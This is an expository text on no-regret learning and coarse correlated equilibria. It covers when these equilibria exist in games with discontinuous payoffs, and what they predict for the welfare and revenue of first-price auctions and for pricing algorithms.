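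Whether regret becomes small depends on how much players see and how long they play. By the bounds above, a firm that learns only from its own sales may need a million rounds to make its regret small, but those bounds allow for the worst possible opponents. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a 2021 result that if all players use a version of Hedge that forecasts the next round, each player's total regret grows only with a power of ln T, instead of with √T.

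Some adaptive players never reach low regret. Hartline notes that several natural families of pricing algorithms have ended up charging more than the competitive price in simulated markets, sometimes because they learned to punish each other's price cuts and sometimes because of statistical mistakes. When two sellers both keep prices high, each would gain by undercutting the other if the other did not react. They therefore have positive regret, and the theorem does not apply to them.

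In 2015, Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos developed a way to look for low regret in real bidding data. The analyst does not know what a click is worth to an advertiser, so the method finds every combination of value and regret that fits the bids. Suppose an advertiser won 50 percent of auctions and paid 0.15 per auction on average. A higher bid would have won 70 percent at an average cost of 0.28, and a lower one 40 percent at 0.07. If a win is worth v, the higher bid implies a regret of at least 0.2v − 0.13, and the lower bid implies at least 0.08 − 0.1v. No value of v makes both bounds zero or less, and the smallest regret that fits is 0.01, at v = 0.70.

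Such data can show that a bidder's regret is not zero, as in this example. But the method chooses the value that makes the bidder's regret look smallest, so a low estimate is weak evidence that bidders have low regret. Laboratory experiments are a better test because the experimenter sets the values. Hartline reports that Noam Nisan and Gali Noti applied a refined version of the method to several experiments with human subjects in 2017, and that it predicted the subjects' values better than classical equilibrium models. Noti and Syrgkanis found in 2021 that a related method predicted how advertisers would respond to changes, such as a different supply of advertising space, better than standard econometric methods. These comparisons suggest that low regret is a better assumption than equilibrium, but they do not show that regret vanishes.

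Low regret is also a weak standard for a player who can spot patterns. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, neither player has any regret or even swap regret, yet either could win every round by anticipating the other's next move. Real players might notice this and stop following the cycle. If both kept their regret low, the new record of play would still be a coarse correlated equilibrium, but possibly a very different one.

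The average record of play determines totals over many rounds, such as a seller's revenue for a year. Xu and Zhao describe results of this kind for congestion games, such as drivers choosing roads. Long-run average welfare under no-regret learning is always at least as good as the standard guarantee for Nash equilibria, even if the players never settle down. But the average is little help in predicting tomorrow's price if prices move in cycles. Xu and Zhao also stress that the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, not necessarily any single one, so even the averages may keep drifting.

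The set also contains many outcomes that particular learning rules never produce. When two friends use Hedge to decide where to meet and which route to take, the scenic route to each place always earns 0.1 less than the direct one, so its weight relative to the direct route shrinks every round. With a learning rate of 0.2, that relative weight falls below one in a million within 700 rounds, and the friends never settle into always taking the scenic route.

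The same happens in Moulin and Vial's game, where a lottery over three outcomes gives each player a payoff of 4 and the Nash equilibrium gives 3. Players who use Hedge gradually abandon the dominated strategies that the lottery relies on and end up in the Nash equilibrium, so they would need a mediator to reach the lottery.

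## Whether coarse correlated equilibria exist when payoffs jump

Hedge picks from a finite list of strategies, so the learning argument for coarse correlated equilibrium does not directly cover games in which players choose prices, bids or positions from a continuum. These are the games in which a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Coarse correlated equilibrium has weaker conditions, so every Nash equilibrium is one, but the weaker conditions often do not restore existence. Some games without a Nash equilibrium have a coarse correlated equilibrium, some have only approximate ones, and some lack even those.

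### Why finite games are safe

Every game with finitely many players and strategies has a coarse correlated equilibrium, however sharply payoffs jump from one strategy to the next. One proof uses the game between a mediator and an inspector. Another uses learning, and its steps show what can go wrong in infinite games.

Let every player use Hedge, updating on what each strategy would earn on average against the others' current mixtures. For any whole number n, if they play long enough, nobody's average regret exceeds 1/n. Averaging the probability of each profile over the rounds gives a joint distribution pₙ, from which no player can gain more than 1/n by refusing in advance. If the game has M profiles, pₙ is a list of M numbers between 0 and 1, and any sequence of such lists has a subsequence that converges to some distribution p. Player i's gain from refusing and always playing b is

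Σ pₙ(s) [uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)].

This sum has M terms and the payoffs in it are fixed numbers, so along the subsequence it converges to the same sum with p in place of pₙ. The sum with pₙ is at most 1/n for each n, so the limit is at most 0, and p is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium.

The existence proof for finite games relies on finiteness in two steps. Hedge's regret bound grows with the number of strategies, so it gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many. With infinitely many strategies, expected payoffs also need not converge when distributions do. Continuous payoffs on compact strategy sets avoid the second problem. *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2008) shows that in such games, every sequence of ever closer approximate correlated equilibria has a limit point, and every limit point is an exact correlated equilibrium. Payoffs that jump can break either step.

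### When correlation restores existence

Combining Hartline's rock-paper-scissors with the Sion–Wolfe game gives a game in which equilibrium requires correlation. This example is not from the literature. Each player picks rock, paper or scissors and also a number from 0 to 1. If the moves differ, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, regardless of the numbers. If the moves match, player 1 gets −3 + u(x, y) and player 2 gets −3 − u(x, y), where u is the Sion–Wolfe payoff of their numbers. Since u lies between −1 and 1, each player gets at most −2 in a tie.

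In any Nash equilibrium of this game, ties would have to occur with positive probability. If they never occurred, the players would have no move in common. Since there are only three moves, one player would always play the same one, say rock. The other would then always play paper, and the first would do better to switch to scissors.

So there is some move, say rock, that both play with positive probability. The number player 1 picks along with rock matters only when player 2 also plays rock, and likewise for player 2. Because the players choose independently, each player's distribution of numbers when playing rock must be a best reply to the other's. These two distributions would form a Nash equilibrium of the Sion–Wolfe game, which has none, so the combined game has none either.

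Close approximate equilibria do not exist either. One player can always gain at least 1/21 times the probability of a tie by changing numbers. If ties are very rare, one player nearly always makes the same move, so either the opponent can gain a lot by beating that move more often, or the predictable player can gain a lot by changing it.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the six untied pairs of moves with equal probability and tells each player only their own move. A player told to play rock knows that the other is equally likely to play paper or scissors, so rock earns 0 on average. Paper would lose to scissors and tie with paper, averaging at most −1.5. Scissors would beat paper and tie with scissors, averaging at most −0.5. Obeying is therefore best, and the same holds for the other two moves. The numbers don't affect payoffs when both players obey, so the mediator can tell both to pick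 0. This is a correlated equilibrium, and therefore also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Correlation works here because the difficulty arises only in ties, which both players want to avoid but cannot if they randomise separately. If they instead take turns switching to the move that beats the other's last one, as in Hartline's cycle, they never tie, and their record of play approaches the mediator's distribution.

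### When only approximate equilibria exist

In the location game, where seller 1 must stay at or below 0.8 and seller 2 at or above it, the sellers have no such common interest, because their shares always add up to 1. Suppose a mediator's joint distribution were a coarse correlated equilibrium. Seller 2 could refuse the plan and stand at 0.8, getting a share of 0.6 − x/2 if seller 1 is at some x below 0.8, and 0.5 if seller 1 is also at 0.8. Both are more than 0.2, so seller 2's expected share under the plan must also be more than 0.2.

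Seller 1 could refuse the plan and stand at 0.8 − d, for any small d, and earn at least 0.8 − d/2 wherever seller 2 stands. So seller 1's expected share under the plan must be at least 0.8. The two shares would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So the game has no coarse correlated equilibrium, and therefore no correlated equilibrium.

It does have approximate ones, because it has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, and any ε-equilibrium is also an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

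Learning can still succeed in this game. Suppose seller 2 always stands at 0.8, and seller 1 stands at 0.8 − 0.8/t in round t, which gives 0, 0.4, about 0.53, and so on. Seller 1's share in round t is 0.8 − 0.4/t, and no fixed position would have averaged as much as 0.8. Seller 1's average regret is therefore below 0.021 after 100 rounds and below 0.003 after 1,000. Seller 2 has no regret, because 0.8 is a dominant strategy.

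Both sellers' regret vanishes, but their record of play converges to both standing at 0.8, which is not an equilibrium. Regret bounds guarantee only an approximate equilibrium after finitely many rounds, so the lack of an exact equilibrium does little to weaken the argument from learning.

### When even approximate equilibria are missing

In two-player zero-sum games, correlation never helps with existence. Let p be an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by refusing, and let w be player 1's expected payoff under p. The marginals p₁ and p₂ describe how often p makes each player use each of their own strategies, ignoring what the other does at the same time. A player who refuses hears no advice, so player 1 would face p₂ and player 2 would face p₁. Therefore

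u(x, p₂) ≤ w + ε for every x, and u(p₁, y) ≥ w − ε for every y.

By the left-hand inequality, player 2 can hold player 1 to w + ε by using p₂ as a mixed strategy, so the upper value is at most w + ε. By the right-hand one, player 1 can guarantee w − ε by using p₁, so the lower value is at least w − ε. Subtracting gives

upper value − lower value ≤ 2ε.

If the two values differ, no ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium exists for any ε below half the difference. In the Sion–Wolfe game the values are 3/7 and 1/3, which differ by 2/21, so none exists for ε below 1/21, the same bound as for Nash equilibrium. In Wald's game the values differ by 2, so none exists for ε below 1. *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (2021) gives the same threshold for approximate Nash equilibria in that game.

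The two inequalities also imply that if the players use p₁ and p₂ independently, their possible gains from deviating add up to at most 2ε. When ε = 0, neither player can gain, so every exact coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game yields an exact Nash equilibrium.

This means that the two players in the Sion–Wolfe game cannot both learn successfully, in the sense of having vanishing average regret. For any record of play, let p₁ and p₂ now be the frequencies with which the players chose their numbers. Their average regrets add up to sup u(·, p₂) − inf u(p₁, ·), which is at least 2/21. After 1,000 rounds, their total regrets therefore add up to at least 95.

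Neither player has a no-regret rule. Suppose player 2 knows player 1's mixture in each round and replies to it. Player 2 can then hold player 1's expected payoff to at most slightly above 1/3. But player 2's average play over the rounds is a mixed strategy, and against any mixed strategy some fixed number earns player 1 at least 3/7, or arbitrarily close to it. Player 1's average regret is therefore about 2/21 or more. The same argument with the roles exchanged applies to player 2.

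Running Hedge on a finite grid does not solve the problem, because players can still regret not playing numbers between the grid points. If both players choose among multiples of 0.1, their regret relative to those eleven numbers vanishes, and their frequencies approach the grid game's equilibrium, in which player 1 averages 0.4. Against these frequencies, player 1 would have averaged 0.6 by always playing 0.45, and player 2 could have held player 1 to 0.2 by doing the same. Each player's regret relative to the whole interval is therefore 0.2 per round. A finer grid with an even number of steps does not change this figure, because any number between the last grid point below 1/2 and 1/2 itself has the same advantage as 0.45 does here.

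### Replacing infinitely many strategies with a finite set

Approximate equilibria do exist if a finite set of strategies is nearly as good as the whole set. More precisely, for every player i and every ε > 0, there must be a finite set Fᵢ such that, against any distribution of the others' play, Fᵢ contains a strategy that no other strategy beats by more than ε. The idea goes back to Tijs's *Nash Equilibria for Noncooperative n-Person Games in Normal Form* (1981). Khan and colleagues describe its central observation as the use of finite sets that nearly contain best replies to everything. *Unified approach to approximate solutions in games and multiobjective programming* (Patrone and Tijs, 1987) gives further conditions for replacing an infinite strategy set with a finite one.

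To see why the condition works, restrict each player i to Fᵢ. The resulting finite game has a coarse correlated equilibrium. If player i refuses to follow it and plays a strategy outside Fᵢ, some strategy in Fᵢ would earn at most ε less. Player i cannot gain by switching to a strategy in Fᵢ, so refusing gains at most ε. The equilibrium of the finite game is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game.

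The same argument, applied to a Nash equilibrium of the finite game, gives an ε-equilibrium of the original. So under this condition the coarse notion has no advantage in existence, but players can learn it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who uses Hedge on Fᵢ for T rounds has an average regret of at most √(ln |Fᵢ| / (2T)) + ε relative to all strategies.

An easy way to check the condition is to find, for each strategy, a single replacement in the finite set that earns at most ε less, whatever the others do. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the object at 1 and may bid any amount from 0 to 1. Rounding each bid up to the next whole cent provides such replacements. The rounded bid wins whenever the original would have won, may turn a tie into a win, and costs at most a cent more. If the rival bids 0.304, for example, a bid of 0.305 earns 0.695, and rounding it up to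 0.31 earns 0.69. Rounding down to 0.30 would lose the auction.

So the 101 bids in whole cents are enough for ε = 0.01. After 1,000 rounds of Hedge on these bids, the bidder's average regret relative to every bid from 0 to 1 is below 0.06. If a bidder values the object at less than 1, bids above that value need a different replacement, because rounding them up would make the bidder win more often at a loss. A bid of 0 does at least as well, since bids above the value never earn more than 0. Rounding may push a bid at or below the value above it, but by less than a cent.

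With private values, a strategy assigns a bid to each value, and the same rounding works if there are finitely many values. If values are independent and drawn from a continuum, one can also group them into narrow bands, because bidders with almost the same value earn almost the same from any given bid.

The location game meets the condition with a single position for each seller. At 0.8 − d, seller 1's payoff is at most d/2 lower than at any other position, and seller 2 can always stand at 0.8.

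In the Sion–Wolfe game, no finite set works. The numbers 0 and 1 are enough for player 1 if player 2 picks a single number, since one of them always earns the maximum of 1, but they are not enough if player 2 randomizes. For any finite set of player 1's choices, let h be a number below 1/2 that is larger than every number in the set below 1/2. If player 2 picks h, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, nothing in the set earns player 1 more than 2/5, while any number between h and 1/2 earns 3/5, so the set falls short by at least 1/5.

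Researchers in learning theory have found other sufficient conditions, which limit how much of Wald's game another game may contain. A game contains a triangle of size n if we can choose n strategies for each player and order them so that player 1's ith strategy beats player 2's jth exactly when i is at least j. Wald's game contains triangles of every size. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, proved that a zero-sum game with only two possible payoffs has a value if its triangles are bounded in size. Holzman's later theorem requires only that the game contain no infinite version of this pattern.

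*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) uses related measures for games with several players and more than two payoffs. Its method starts with short lists of strategies and repeatedly adds best replies to earlier play. If the measures are finite, it reaches an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after finitely many steps, though in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the measure. In Wald's game, the players would keep adding larger numbers forever.

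These conditions exclude most games with ties over a continuum. In a first-price auction with values of 1, suppose each bidder has n possible bids between 0.40 and 0.50, with the two bidders' bids alternating in size. The higher bid always wins, so the bids form a triangle of size n, and the difference between winning and losing is at least 0.5. Triangles of every size therefore exist, yet rounding up shows that approximate equilibria exist too, because a bidder can pay one cent more and beat every bid they would otherwise have tied or narrowly beaten. In the Sion–Wolfe game, a player has no substitute for getting closer to 1/2 that sacrifices so little payoff.

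### What the general existence theorems cover

According to their abstract, Hart and Schmeidler extended their 1989 existence result to infinite games, including some without a Nash equilibrium. Khan and colleagues report that these games have infinitely many players, each with finitely many actions, and bounded, measurable payoffs. The extension therefore does not cover auctions or price competition in which players choose from infinitely many bids or prices.

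Nash equilibria can fail to exist in games with discontinuous payoffs. *Symmetry equilibria and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* recounts that Peleg found an example in 1969. A game of this kind has one player for each whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each plays 0 or 1. Playing 0 earns nothing. Playing 1 earns 1 if only finitely many players play 1, and −1 if infinitely many do.

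If the players randomise independently, the probability that infinitely many play 1 is either 0 or 1, by a standard result in probability theory. If it is 0, everyone wants to play 1, and if it is 1, everyone wants to play 0. Either way, the players' best replies contradict the assumed probability.

A mediator can solve the problem by flipping a coin. If it lands heads, the mediator draws a whole number N, with probability 1/n of being at least n, and tells players 1 to N to play 1 and the rest to play 0. If it lands tails, the mediator independently tells each player n to play 1 with probability 1/n. Only finitely many players play 1 after heads, but infinitely many do after tails, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Player n is told to play 1 with probability 1/n in both cases, so players learn nothing about the coin from their advice. Playing 1 therefore earns 0 on average,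 the same as playing 0, so every player is willing to follow the advice.

Correlation also helps when players receive private signals. Stinchcombe (2011), in *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies*, studied games in which payoffs are continuous in the players' actions but a Nash equilibrium may not exist. In one example, payoffs still jump in the limit of a sequence of strategies. Two players see the same random number between 0 and 1 and then choose left or right. Each earns 10 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. If they divide the interval into equal stripes and alternate between left and right, they always match and each earns 6 on average, however narrow the stripes are. In the limit, as the stripes narrow, each player's strategy becomes a separate coin toss, and each earns only 3 on average. A correlated strategy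 can preserve the coordination in the limit, and Stinchcombe proved that a correlated equilibrium always exists in these games.

Andrzej Nowak studied coarse correlated equilibrium in discontinuous games in a 1990 paper, under the name "correlated weak equilibrium". The Sion–Wolfe game has no such equilibrium even though its strategy sets are compact and its payoffs are bounded, so any existence theorem for discontinuous games must also restrict the jumps. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) applies the concept to games that move between states over time, where players' choices affect which state comes next. Under conditions on these transitions, it proves that the games have approximate equilibria and exact weak correlated equilibria, both with choices that depend only on the current state.

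Rahman (2008), in *The Alternative to Equilibrium Existence*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a correlated equilibrium to exist, assuming only that payoffs are bounded and measurable. A deviation profile specifies how each player departs from the mediator's advice. It is unprofitable under a joint distribution if the players' gains from it add up to zero or less. A sequence of deviation profiles is consistent if a single joint distribution makes every profile in it unprofitable. A correlated equilibrium exists exactly when every sequence of deviation profiles has a consistent subsequence. Rahman notes that this condition does not characterise Nash equilibrium.

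The location game fails the test. In the nth deviation profile, seller 1 always stands at 0.8 − 1/(2n) and seller 2 always stands at 0.8. Whatever joint distribution the mediator uses, seller 2's deviation earns an average share that exceeds 0.2 by a fixed amount, and the lower bound on seller 1's share approaches 0.8 as n grows. For all large enough n, the two shares therefore add up to more than 1, the total the sellers get by obeying. No joint distribution can make infinitely many of these profiles unprofitable. One such sequence shows that a game has no correlated equilibrium, but proving that an equilibrium exists means checking every sequence, which is usually much harder than finding a finite set of near-best replies.

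## What coarse correlated equilibrium predicts in a first-price auction

First-price auctions have approximate coarse correlated equilibria even though a bidder's payoff jumps at ties, and bidders who use the Hedge algorithm can reach them. Google's advertising exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

The simplest case to analyse is an auction in which bidders know one another's values for the object. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, note that in every Nash equilibrium of this auction, pure or mixed, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays at least the second-highest value. Coarse correlated equilibrium makes a much weaker prediction, guaranteeing a good share of the possible welfare but allowing the seller's revenue to fall to about a quarter of what Nash equilibrium predicts.

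### A welfare guarantee without a Nash equilibrium

Welfare is the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue. The price cancels out, so welfare equals the winner's value, which is at most the highest value, h. To bound welfare from below, suppose the bidder with value h refuses the mediator's plan and always bids h/2. Let p be the highest bid in the plan.

- If h/2 beats every other bid, the bidder earns h/2, which is at least h/2 − p.
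- If it does not, somebody else has bid at least h/2. Then h/2 − p is zero or negative, and the bidder earns at least 0.

So refusing earns this bidder at least h/2 − p whatever the others bid. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no bidder can expect to gain by refusing the plan, so this bidder's expected payoff is at least h/2 − E[p]. The other bidders could always bid 0, so each has an expected payoff of at least 0. Adding the seller's expected revenue, E[p], gives an expected welfare of at least h/2.

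Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, use the same deviation for Nash equilibria. It also works for coarse correlated equilibria because a bidder can choose h/2 without knowing anything about the others' bids. The argument extends to learners who are only close to an equilibrium. If each of n bidders has an average regret of at most ε, their average welfare is at least h/2 − nε.

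This argument is an example of a general method. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any values, each bidder i has a deviation aᵢ*, possibly random, such that for every profile of bids b,

Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, b₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · (highest possible welfare) − μ · (revenue at b).

Every coarse correlated equilibrium of a (λ, μ)-smooth auction achieves at least a fraction λ/max(1, μ) of the maximum welfare, by the same steps as above. The deviation to h/2 shows that the first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth. As *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) recounts, Tim Roughgarden proved that welfare bounds derived this way extend automatically from pure equilibria to mixed, correlated and coarse correlated ones.

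Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, adapted the method to auctions and found a better deviation. The bidder with value h draws a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)h with probability density 1/(h − x). If the highest rival bid is r, the expected payoff is at least the integral of (h − x) · 1/(h − x) from r to (1 − 1/e)h, which is (1 − 1/e)h − r. The density rises with the bid, which exactly offsets the smaller profit from winning with a higher bid. The first-price auction is therefore (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, and welfare is at least 63 percent of the maximum.

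Their definition also lets a deviation depend on the bid the player was about to make, which helps with auctions held one after another. With such deviations, the guarantee covers only correlated equilibria, since a player who rejects the plan in advance does not know which bid it would have assigned them.

The method does not require a formula for the equilibrium, so it also covers auctions whose equilibria are hard to find or that have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the all-pay auction, the bidder with the highest value, h, can deviate to a bid drawn uniformly from 0 to h. If the highest rival bid is r, this bidder wins with probability at least 1 − r/h and pays h/2 on average, and so earns at least h/2 − r. Welfare is therefore at least half the maximum.

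With private values, the deviation still works because bidders need to know only their own value. Roughgarden and colleagues point out that it works even if the values are correlated. For Nash equilibria with independent private values, *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022) proved that welfare in the worst case is exactly 1 − 1/e² of the optimum, or about 86.5 percent.

The 63 percent bound also holds when a seller runs many first-price auctions at once, provided that winning one item never makes another more valuable. In this setting, even Nash equilibria can approach the bound. Suppose two bidders each want one of two identical items, value it at 1, and can bid on only one. In a mixed equilibrium, each chooses an item at random, so half the time both bid on the same item and the other item goes unsold. Average welfare is therefore 1.5 instead of the maximum of 2. With n bidders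 and n items, the share of maximum welfare achieved falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as n grows.

### An equilibrium with a quarter of the revenue

Suppose two bidders each value the object at 1. In any Nash equilibrium the price is 1 and both earn nothing. Let a mediator draw a random number x and tell both bidders to bid it, with a coin toss deciding who wins. Each bidder's expected payoff is (1 − E[x])/2, and we can choose the distribution of x so that neither bidder gains by refusing to follow the mediator.

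Let F(x) be the probability that the mediator's number is at most x, and let u be each bidder's expected payoff under the plan. A bidder who refuses and bids b > 0 wins with probability F(b) and expects F(b)(1 − b). The lowest prices that deter refusal are those that make this equal to u for every b, so

F(x) = u/(1 − x) for x from 0 to 1 − u.

The expected price is the integral of 1 − F(x) over this range, which is 1 − u + u ln u. Each bidder's payoff must be half of what the price leaves over:

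u = (u − u ln u)/2, so ln u = −1 and u = 1/e.

Each bidder earns 1/e on average, about 0.37, and the seller expects 1 − 2/e, about 0.26. Both bid 0 with probability 0.37, and neither ever bids more than 0.63. A bidder who ignores the recommended bids and always bids 0.50 wins 74 percent of the time and earns 0.50 per win, so the average payoff is still 0.37.

Feldman and colleagues give this example and prove that it is the worst case. For any number of bidders and any values, revenue in a coarse correlated equilibrium is at least 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value. For two bidders with value 1, the proof reverses the derivation above. If revenue is R, the bidders' payoffs sum to 1 − R, so one of them earns at most α = (1 − R)/2. That bidder must not gain by switching to any fixed bid, which requires the distribution of prices to satisfy F(x) ≤ α/(1 − x) and so R ≥ 1 − α + α ln α. Substituting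 R = 1 − 2α gives α ≤ 1/e, and so R ≥ 1 − 2/e.

The loss shrinks quickly as more bidders compete. Feldman and colleagues show that when n bidders all value the object at 1, revenue is at least 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.59 for three bidders and 0.91 for five.

The example does not depend on a continuum of bids or on exact indifference. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) have both bidders make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with probability 1/4 each. Each bidder expects 0.271. If bids are in whole cents, a bidder who refuses to take part does best by bidding 0.47, which beats the two lower prices and earns 0.265. The seller gets 0.46 on average.

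When values differ, the wrong bidder can also win. Suppose Alice values the object at 1 and Bob at 0. Both bid the same x, drawn from the distribution above, and Alice wins unless x = 0. Alice wins with probability 1 − 1/e and pays 1 − 2/e on average, for an expected payoff of 1/e, which is also the most any refusal would earn. Bob wins only at a price of 0, so Bob loses nothing. Welfare is 1 − 1/e, exactly the smoothness bound. (The example needs a convenient tie rule, but raising the intended winner's bid very slightly gives an approximate equilibrium under any rule.)

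In this plan Bob bids up to 0.63 for something worthless to him, and such bids are weakly dominated. Feldman and colleagues prove that if nobody bids above their own value, welfare is at least 81 percent of the maximum, and this bound is also tight. In the worst case the values are 1 and about 0.73, and the bidder with the higher value wins only about a third of the time. The revenue bound stays at 26 percent, because nobody overbids in the example with equal values.

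### Why correlated equilibrium avoids the loss

The low-revenue plan works only because the bidders commit before learning what they will be told to bid. A bidder told to bid 0.30 knows that the rival will also bid 0.30. Bidding 0.31 would then earn 0.69 for certain instead of 0.70 half the time.

Feldman and colleagues turn this into a proof that the object never sells below the second-highest value in a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two bidders value the object at 1 and the lowest prices in the plan are between 0.30 and 0.31. One of the bidders wins at most half of the sales in this range. Whenever the plan tells this bidder to bid 0.31 or less, they could bid 0.32 and win all of those sales. They would pay at most 0.02 more for each sale they already win and earn 0.68 on each of the others. The others are at least as common, so the change raises their profit. The same argument applies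 to any lowest price below the second-highest value.

A similar argument shows that only a bidder with the highest value can win. Every correlated equilibrium therefore produces the same winners and payments as some mixture of pure equilibria. Kolumbus and Nisan note that bidders whose swap regret vanishes must approach this outcome.

### Which outcomes ordinary learners reach

Low regret alone cannot rule out the 26 percent outcome, because for every coarse correlated equilibrium, some no-regret algorithms lead to it. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a pair of algorithms that play a fixed schedule of bids with the equilibrium's frequencies. Each switches to an ordinary learning rule if the other departs from the schedule. But these algorithms have the collusive plan built in, unlike the standard bidding software an advertiser would install.

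Standard learning rules such as Hedge are mean-based: they almost never choose a strategy whose total payoff so far is much lower than another's. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two bidders use mean-based no-regret rules and the long-run distribution of their bids converges, the bidder with the higher value nearly always wins and pays about the other's value. If their values are equal, both bid close to that value.

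In the plan with four prices, when the rival bids 0, a bid of 0.01 earns 0.99 and a bid of 0 earns 0.50 on average. At the other three prices both bids lose. The total earned by bidding 0.01 therefore grows faster, and a mean-based bidder stops bidding 0. Once both bidders have stopped, 0.46 is the lowest price, and 0.47 earns more than 0.46 for the same reason. The process continues until the price is close to 1.

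Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, examine when the record does settle down. Their bidders have fixed whole-number values and bid whole numbers below them. The result depends on how many bidders share the highest value:

- **Three or more:** with a value of 10, for example, all of them end up bidding 9, which is the Nash equilibrium.
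- **Two:** they end up bidding 9 or 8 in nearly every round. Against a rival who bids 8, bidding 8 earns 2 half the time and bidding 9 earns 1 for certain, so the process can stop one step early.
- **One:** play may never settle into a Nash equilibrium.

In their example of the last case, the values are 10, 7 and 7, and every bidder follows the leader, choosing the bid with the highest total payoff so far. The first bidder always bids 7, while the other two bid 6 and 1, then 1 and 6, then 1 and 1, and repeat. The third round of each cycle is not an equilibrium, because the first bidder could have won with a bid of 2. But the first bidder wins every round at a price of 7, so the seller still gets the second-highest value, which is the Nash equilibrium revenue, even though the bids never settle into a Nash equilibrium.

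These theorems don't show how long learning takes. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, Hedge bidders with equal values were perhaps the slowest to converge, and Deng and colleagues do not know the convergence rate. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends Kolumbus and Nisan's result to auctions with a reserve price and bidders who differ in how much they care about payments.

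Their other results show how much depends on the rules of the auction. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is a weakly dominant strategy. But when two Hedge bidders have values of 1 and 0.5, the winner pays only about 0.27 on average. The bidder with the lower value soon loses every round whatever they bid, so their bids don't rise to 0.5. A user with a value of 0.4 can profit by telling their own bidding software that the value is 1. In the first-price auction, users have essentially no reason to misreport.

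With two advertising slots, one of which gets twice as many clicks as the other, the bids of Hedge bidders in a first-price auction keep cycling. They rise together to half the value, fall back to near 0 and rise again. When both bidders have a value of 1, each earns about 0.52, compared with 0.50 in the Nash equilibrium, and the seller gets 31 percent of the welfare instead of 33 percent. Kolumbus and Nisan calculate that the seller's share can fall to 11 percent if the users also choose which values to report.

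### Learners who follow the gradient

Another approach is to find extra conditions that a particular learning rule satisfies. Ahunbay does this for gradient ascent, in which players repeatedly move their strategy a small step in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. For any smooth function h of the players' strategies, each step changes h by approximately the step size times a sum over the players, where each player's term is the slope of h in their strategy multiplied by the slope of their payoff in their strategy. Since h is bounded, its total change is also bounded, so this sum must average about zero over time.

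Nudging the players' strategies in the direction that raises h would therefore have gained them almost nothing in total. Every smooth h gives such a condition, and suitable choices of h give the conditions of coarse correlated equilibrium. The result requires smooth payoffs and players who use the same step sizes. A first-price auction has smooth payoffs only if players choose probabilities over a finite list of bids.

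Such refinements matter most when values are private. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that if the distribution of values is not concave, for example because higher values are more likely than lower ones, the set of coarse correlated equilibria stays large however fine the grid of bids is, and can include outcomes far from the competitive one. Low regret therefore cannot explain why gradient learners converge in simulations. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) adds that earlier theory had not shown that simple no-regret rules lead to the second-price outcome, a problem left open by Kolumbus and Nisan and by Deng and colleagues.

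### Exploiting a learner

All these predictions assume that every bidder is learning. Suppose a learner using Hedge faces a rival who knows how Hedge works. Both value the object at 1 and bid in whole cents. In each round, the rival bids 0 with probability 0.6 and 0.50 with probability 0.4. The learner earns 0.594 on average by bidding 0.01 and only 0.49 by bidding 0.51, so it learns to bid 0.01. The rival then wins 40 percent of the auctions at a price of 0.50 and earns 0.20 per round on average. In a Nash equilibrium on this grid, each would earn at most 0.01.

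The best such commitment uses the distribution from the 26 percent example, with slightly more weight on 0 so that the learner strictly prefers to bid 0.01. The rival and the learner each earn close to 1/e, so the loss falls on the seller, whose revenue is again about 0.26.

A bidder without swap regret would respond in the same way, since 0.01 is the best reply. But the rival has high regret, because always bidding 0.02 against the learner's actual bids would have earned 0.98. The record of play is therefore not a coarse correlated equilibrium, and a strategic player can profit by accepting high regret.

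In some games, an opponent can exploit Hedge further by changing their behaviour over time, as in the earlier example of swap regret. Hartline credits this finding to Braverman and co-authors (2018) and Deng and co-authors (2019). *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* notes that a strategic seller can also manipulate mean-based bidders.

### Pricing algorithms

The same problem arises when sellers compete on price, except that a coarse correlated equilibrium can keep prices high instead of bids low. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) constructs a market in which the competitive price is 2 but a monopolist would raise the price without limit. For any price above 2, some coarse correlated equilibrium has both sellers always charging at least that much. Some no-regret algorithms can therefore sustain these prices.

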